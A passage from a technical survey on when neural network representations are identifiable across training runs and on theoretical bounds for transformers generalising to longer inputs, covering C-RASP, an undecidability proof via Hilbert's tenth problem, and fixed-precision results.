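| Student, absolute logit differences | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student, squared logit differences | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

Guessing gives an attribute accuracy of about 3%, so the first student retained almost no linearly decodable information about the attributes, even though it predicted the classes as well as the teacher. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect that the theorem describes. The students trained on logits also ended up with a lower divergence from the teacher, so part of the difference may come from how easy each loss is to minimise.

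On CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, matching logits raised the mean canonical correlation from 0.52 to about 0.76. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet tested language models. They warn that matching logits forces a student to copy the teacher's scores for very unlikely labels, which may be mostly noise.

### Inner layers

The softmax theorem covers only the last representation, which enters the logits linearly. Earlier representations pass through non-linear layers, which could undo any invertible distortion of them. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) limits this freedom by restricting how much the later layers can stretch or compress distances.

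Statistical identifiability means that every optimal training run leads to the same representation, up to a simple transformation such as a rotation. Structural identifiability means that the representation also matches the true latent factors. These definitions allow an error $\epsilon$.

Split a network into an encoder $f$, which produces the inner representation, and a decoder $g$, which turns it into the output. The decoder is locally bi-Lipschitz with constant $1+L$ if it changes small distances by at most that factor in either direction. Suppose the training objective determines the output $g(f(x))$ uniquely. An autoencoder that reconstructs its inputs perfectly is one example. Then the inner representations of any two optimal networks agree, up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

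$$\epsilon=c\,\Delta\sqrt{2L+L^2},$$

where $c$ and $\Delta$ do not depend on the network.

If $L=0$, both decoders preserve small distances, so the map from one inner representation to the other must preserve them too. That map can only be a combination of rotation, reflection and shift. The square root makes the guarantee sensitive to small departures from this case. A distortion of 1% gives an error of $0.14\,c\Delta$, and 10% gives $0.46\,c\Delta$.

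Ordinary networks can distort distances far more. Nelson and colleagues trained autoencoders on handwritten digits. The decoders had three layers, with units that multiply negative inputs by a factor $\alpha$, so the constant $1+L$ is at most $1/\alpha^3$, which is 1.4 for $\alpha=0.9$ and 8 for $\alpha=0.5$. As predicted, pairs of networks had more similar representations when the measured distortion was smaller. Common regularisation methods also push networks towards preserving distances, but the constant is hard to measure in a large model.

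Nelson and colleagues compared pretrained models from separate training runs of the same architecture. They found the best transformation from one model's representation to the other's and measured the remaining error as a share of the representation's diameter, which is the largest distance between any two points. For two runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the error was 15% with a rigid transformation and 13% with a general linear one. For two ResNet-18 image classifiers, it was 21% and 18%. They describe the linear alignment of the language models as excellent, but an error of 13% of the diameter may be large compared with typical distances between points.

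In theory, applying ICA to each network separately leaves only the order and signs of the coordinates undetermined, without requiring paired representations. In practice, it achieved 25% of the improvement that the best rigid transformation gave for the two Pythia runs, and 40% for the ResNets.

### From consistent to correct representations

To reach structural identifiability, Nelson and colleagues also assume that the true mixing function is nearly distance-preserving, that the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, and that the autoencoder reconstructs its inputs perfectly. Their example is a white square that moves across a black image. A small movement changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is, so equal movements change the image equally. Strictly, the edges have to be slightly blurred, because with sharp edges the Euclidean distance between two images grows with the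 square root of the movement. If the square's size also varies, the same movement changes more pixels when the square is larger, and the error bound becomes weaker.

One comparison used four collections of rendered or photographed scenes with known factors, and scored models on how well each coordinate isolates a single factor. Applying ICA to an ordinary autoencoder raised its score from 0.39 to 0.65, while the best specialised method scored 0.59. On the only collection of real photographs, which show a robot arm, the autoencoder with ICA scored 0.44 and the best method scored 0.51. These are best-case results, because the researchers used the true factors to choose among trained models.

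A test on microscope images comes closer to an actual distribution shift. Nelson and colleagues used representations from OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder trained to reconstruct hidden parts of cell images, to predict whether a particular gene had been disabled. They trained a classifier on 80% of the laboratory plates and tested it on the rest. Plates differ in technical details unrelated to biology.

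Averaged over six genes, the AUC was 0.69 with the original representation and 0.72 after rescaling the coordinates to be uncorrelated and have equal variance. Rotating the rescaled coordinates by ICA raised it to 0.73, whereas a random rotation lowered it to 0.70. The classifier used decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time, so they benefit when a single coordinate carries the relevant biology. A linear classifier, by contrast, could undo a rotation. The gain supports using ICA on new plates, but it cannot confirm that the method recovered the true biological factors, because these are unknown.

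### What agreement in training implies for new inputs

All these results about trained networks compare representations on inputs from one distribution. For softmax models, the proof of linear identifiability also shows when two models agree on other inputs. Suppose two language models give identical predictions on every text in the source distribution, and the diversity condition holds there. The matrix $A$ then depends only on their label vectors, so it is the same for every input. The two models make the same prediction at a new input $x$ if and only if $f(x)=Af'(x)$. The source data do not ensure this equality if $x$ lies outside the source support.

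This limits what we can infer from probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept in a network's representation. Suppose a linear probe on one model correctly recognises false statements in ordinary text. The matrix $A$ converts it into a probe on the second model that gives the same answers for all source texts. On a new kind of text, the two probes can disagree, and even if they agree, both can be wrong.

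One can check the agreement using unlabelled target inputs, because the bound based on logits holds for any input distribution. If the logit distance on the target is small compared with $m\mu$, also measured on the target, the two last-layer representations are almost linearly related there. But two image classifiers that both rely on grass to recognise cows could pass this test on photographs of cows on snow and misclassify all of them.

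## Generalising to longer inputs in transformers

An input longer than any in the training set lies outside the training support. This shift can be stated exactly. A model learns from strings of up to $N$ symbols and must then answer correctly at every length. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, face this shift regularly because long training examples are rare and expensive, while conversations and documents can be very long.

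Results on addition are uneven. In work from 2021, models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones, although training on 30-digit numbers was enough for adding 60-digit ones. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) reached 2.5 times the training length with a suitable data format and position encoding, but the results varied greatly with the random starting weights and the order of the training data.

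### An ideal learner

In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) ignore the difficulties of real training and ask how long the training strings must be for the best possible learner to generalise to longer ones. The learner must answer yes or no for every string, and some program of size at most $c$ gives the correct answers. The learner knows $c$, receives the correct answer for every string of up to $N$ symbols and has unlimited computing time. It returns the smallest program that fits these answers.

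The required $N$ is the length complexity,

$$N(c)=\max_{P\not\equiv Q}\ \min\{|w| : P(w)\neq Q(w)\},$$

where $P$ and $Q$ range over all pairs of programs of size at most $c$ that differ on some string, and $|w|$ is the length of the string $w$. With shorter training strings, two different programs can fit all the data, and any learner is wrong about one of them. Once the data include all strings of length $N(c)$, every program of size at most $c$ that fits them gives the correct answer at every length.

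For finite automata, which read a string while moving between a fixed number of states, $N(c)$ is at most $2c-2$, where $c$ is the number of states. For context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as those in programming languages, $N(c)$ is finite for every $c$, but no algorithm can compute an upper bound on it.

### Programs that count

To apply this to transformers, researchers describe them in C-RASP, a small programming language that Yang and Chiang introduced in 2024. Each line of a C-RASP program is true or false at each position of the string. A line can check the current symbol, combine earlier lines with "and", "or" and "not", or compare a weighted sum of counts with a constant. The count $\#[\phi]$ is the number of positions so far where $\phi$ is true. The program accepts the string if its last line is true at the last position.

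The language MAJORITY contains all strings with more $a$'s than $b$'s, and its program has one line:

$$\#[a]-\#[b]>0.$$

On the string $abbaa$, the difference is 1, 0, $-1$, 0 and finally 1, so the program accepts. Its depth is 1 because it doesn't count the results of other counts. Checking that brackets are balanced and never nested more than four deep takes depth 2. With $a$ as the opening bracket and $b$ as the closing bracket, the program checks that $\#[a]-\#[b]$ lies between 0 and 4 at every position and is 0 at the end.

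Transformers are suited to counting because attention combines information from earlier positions. If attention weights those positions equally, it computes the share of them that have some property, and comparing shares amounts to comparing counts. C-RASP programs recognise exactly the same languages as transformers that round all numbers to a fixed precision except inside attention, and program depth corresponds to the number of layers.

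Programs with larger constants can require longer strings to tell apart. MAJORITY and the program $99\,\#[a]-100\,\#[b]>0$ agree on every string of up to 198 letters. They first differ on strings with 100 $a$'s and 99 $b$'s.

Chen and colleagues proved computable bounds for two kinds of program whose constants are at most $T$. One-layer programs that compare a weighted count with a multiple of the string's length plus a constant have a length complexity of order $T^2$. For $T=10$ and a constant factor of 1, the learner needs all of the about $2.5\times10^{30}$ strings of up to 100 letters.

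The two-layer programs check, at every position, whether one symbol's share of the string so far exceeds each of $K$ thresholds. They then count how often each check succeeds and compare a weighted sum of the counts with a multiple of the string's length. Their length complexity is at most $T^{O(K)}$.

### No computable bound from depth two

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that these bounds do not extend to all C-RASP programs. At depth two and above, $N(c)$ grows faster than any computable function. The same holds for transformers that have two or more layers and do not round inside attention.

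The proof begins with a lemma of Chen and colleagues that a computable bound exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether two programs are equivalent. Given a bound, one can decide equivalence by running both programs on all strings up to that length. Conversely, given a test for equivalence, one can list all pairs of programs of size at most $c$, find the shortest string on which each inequivalent pair differs, and take the length of the longest such string as the bound.

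An algorithm that decides equivalence could also decide whether a program accepts at least one string, by comparing it with a program that rejects everything. Yang and colleagues use Hilbert's tenth problem to show that no algorithm can decide this. In 1970, Matiyasevich completed the proof that Hilbert's problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in whole numbers.

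Any such equation can be broken down into steps of the form $x=c$, $x+y=z$ and $x\cdot y=z$. A string represents the value of a variable by how often the variable's letter occurs, so the first two kinds of step are simple comparisons of counts. Multiplication uses two additional letters, $Y$ and $Z$. For $2\cdot3=6$ the string is

$$xx\quad zzyZZY\quad zzyZZY\quad zzyZZY.$$

It contains two $x$'s, three $y$'s and six $z$'s. The program checks that the letters come in the right order, that at every $y$ the $z$'s outnumber the $Z$'s by exactly the number of $x$'s, and that at every $Y$ there are as many $z$'s as $Z$'s. So each block must contain as many $z$'s as there are $x$'s, and there is one block for each $y$.

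The full program takes a string with one segment for each step of the equation, with separators between them, and checks that each variable has the same count in every segment. As printed, this check would force a variable to be zero if any step did not contain it, but comparing only the segments in which the variable occurs fixes this. The program accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution.

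A final construction turns any program into one of depth two without changing whether it accepts any string at all. It adds marks to the string that record the results of the inner counts, and the new program checks that the marks are correct.

The strings can become very long, as the equation $x^2=61y^2+1$ shows. Its smallest solution with $y\ge1$ is $x=1{,}766{,}319{,}049$ and $y=226{,}153{,}980$. The corresponding program has only a few short segments to check, but it accepts no string with fewer than $3\times10^{18}$ letters. A learner that had seen all shorter strings would conclude that the program rejects every string.

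Unlike the hardness results for halfspaces, this theorem needs no unproved assumption and holds even for a learner with unlimited computing time. It is consistent with the earlier bound for two layers, because the two-layer programs of Chen and colleagues have no constant terms and so cannot check that at most four brackets are open. Izzo and colleagues proved another bound for two-layer transformers whose internal functions are Lipschitz, but all the translations of C-RASP into transformers that Yang and colleagues know of use a non-Lipschitz function, such as one that jumps from 0 to 1.

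### Fixed precision

A computable bound does exist if the transformer also rounds inside attention. Very small attention weights then become zero, so each position can attend to only a limited number of others. Such transformers recognise the same languages as C-RASP$_+$, the version of C-RASP without negative numbers. A C-RASP$_+$ program can count only up to a threshold, so it cannot express MAJORITY.

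Yang and colleagues prove that the length complexity of C-RASP$_+$ is exponential in the size of the program. They first replace counts with statements about what has occurred earlier. For example, "at least three $a$'s" becomes "an $a$, before it another $a$, and before that another". A constant with $n$ binary digits can require about $2^n$ nested statements, which is why the length complexity is exponential.

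If a formula of this kind accepts at least one string, it also accepts a short one. Once a statement that something has occurred earlier becomes true, it stays true. We can therefore shorten any accepted string by keeping only its last position and, for each such statement, the first position where the thing it describes occurred. Every statement keeps its truth value at the remaining positions, so the formula still accepts the shortened string, whose length is at most the number of statements plus one.

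The exponential growth is unavoidable. The constant in the condition "exactly $2^{30}$ $a$'s" takes only 31 binary digits to write, but the shortest string that satisfies the condition has about a billion letters. For a transformer with $p$ bits of precision, $d$ dimensions and $L$ layers, the length complexity is also exponential in a polynomial of $p$, $d$ and $L$.

*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that any two different C-RASP$_+$ programs disagree on some string with a compressed description of polynomial length. For example, $a^{1000}b$ is a compressed description of a thousand $a$'s followed by a $b$. Exponentially many well-chosen training strings are therefore enough, even though the number of strings up to an exponential length is doubly exponential. The same result holds for C-RASP programs of depth 1.

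This helps explain how transformers perform on parity, the task of deciding whether a string has an even number of $a$'s. Transformers fail to generalise to longer strings on this task, as expected, because C-RASP cannot express it. But they also fail on bounded parity, where strings have at most $k$ $a$'s, even for $k=50$, although C-RASP can express this task. The program for bounded parity has size polynomial in $k$, so the bound on the number of training strings is exponential in $k$. The program for "more than $k$ $a$'s" only has to store the number $k$, so its bound is polynomial in $k$. In experiments by Zetzsche and colleagues, transformers also generalised much better on this task than on bounded parity. Both bounds are upper limits, however, so they do not prove that bounded parity needs more data.

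### A few long strings

A real training set is a sample, and a trained model usually makes some mistakes. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn give bounds for this case in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (October 2026). They assume that a fixed-precision transformer, the teacher, gives the correct answers and that the learner finds another, the student, that fits the sample perfectly.

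The proof turns the comparison between the teacher and student transformers into an automaton that can stay in a state or move on but never returns to a state it has left. Let $C$ be an upper limit on the length of its longest chain of states. If the teacher and student agree on all strings of up to $C$ symbols, they agree on all strings, because a longer string cannot lead the automaton to any new state.

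For random strings over $s$ symbols, each symbol moves the automaton on with probability at least $1/s$ until it reaches a final state. Let $a_C(K)$ be the probability that at least $C$ of $K$ independent events occur if each has probability $1/s$. With $N$ random training strings of up to $K$ symbols, the student's error on random strings of up to any greater length is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

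$$\frac{s}{s-1}\cdot\frac{B_\delta}{N\,a_C(K)},$$

where $B_\delta$ depends on $\delta$ and on the sizes of the teacher and the student.

For $s=2$ and $C=20$, $a_C(K)$ is about one in a million at $K=20$, 0.05 at $K=30$ and 0.56 at $K=40$. Doubling the length from 20 to 40 reduces the number of strings needed for the same bound by a factor of about 590,000. Beyond 40, longer strings help little, because $a_C(K)$ cannot exceed 1. Henry and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form for some families of tasks and input distributions, so the trade-off is not just a result of how the upper bound was proved.

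One of their tasks, in which the model must detect whether all 15 letters of an alphabet have occurred, shows why. Short strings are almost never positive examples, since a random string of 15 letters contains all of them only about three times in a million. A random string of 50 letters does so about 60% of the time.

Henry and colleagues tested this and two other kinds of task with ordinary gradient-based training, keeping only models that fitted the training data perfectly. For the same total number of training symbols, fewer but longer strings often gave higher accuracy on test strings five times as long as those in training. Tasks that needed a larger teacher also needed more and longer training strings, while the student's size mattered less than the theory predicts.

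Henry and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds give no usable numbers for real language models. They offer two formulas for $C$ and use the smaller result. For 12 layers, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 16-bit numbers and attention heads with 64 dimensions, both formulas give values above $10^{47}$, even with an unspecified constant set to 1. The main results also leave out information about positions. Attention heads that see only nearby symbols can partly substitute for it, but adding them makes the requirements stricter.

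### Approximate answers and ordinary tasks

In the example with $s=2$ and $C=20$, a student that is wrong on at most 1% of random strings of up to 78 letters is wrong on less than 3% of random strings of up to any greater length. This requirement is much weaker than perfect learning, and a model can meet it while making systematic errors. Suppose the task is to detect at least 20 $a$'s. A model that accepts every string of more than 1,000 letters would be wrong on every string of that length with fewer than 20 $a$'s, but random strings that long almost never have so few. Henry and colleagues extend their results to some other distributions, but a guarantee for one kind of long string need not hold for another.

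Their approximate guarantee applies only to fixed precision. The undecidability theorem for C-RASP concerns perfect learning. In the $x^2=61y^2+1$ example, a model that always answers no is wrong only on the rare strings that encode a solution.

For any single task that C-RASP can express, the ideal learner still finds the correct program once the training strings are long enough, but the theorem implies that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length from the program's size. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes the corresponding guarantee for transformers. This guarantee is also asymptotic and applies to an idealised sequence of transformers trained on longer and longer inputs.

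Ordinary tasks rarely resemble encoded polynomial equations, and C-RASP predicts fairly well on which of them transformers can generalise to longer inputs. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) tested this on regular languages, which are those that finite automata recognise. When C-RASP could express the language, transformers generalised reliably to much longer strings. Otherwise, their accuracy collapsed beyond the training length. A polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether C-RASP can express a given regular language.

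Transformers that generalise to longer inputs still lose accuracy once the inputs are long enough. Yang and colleagues mention models that generalised from 50 symbols to 150, or from 40 to 500, before accuracy declined. They suggest that one reason is the need for extremely long training strings. That seems doubtful for tasks that short, simple programs can solve, since the ideal learner may need only short strings for these. The strong effect of the random seed suggests that the training method is responsible instead.

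Real computers use fixed precision, so strictly the exponential bound applies to them and the undecidability theorem does not. Yet in experiments, transformers have generalised to longer strings on MAJORITY, which no fixed-precision transformer can recognise at every length. This is consistent with fixed precision because Zetzsche and colleagues show that, up to any given length, a C-RASP program can be rewritten as a C-RASP$_+$ program of polynomial size. Undecidability also doesn't arise if answers need to be correct only up to 1,000 symbols, since there are finitely many strings to check, but even a two-letter alphabet gives about $10^{301}$ of them.
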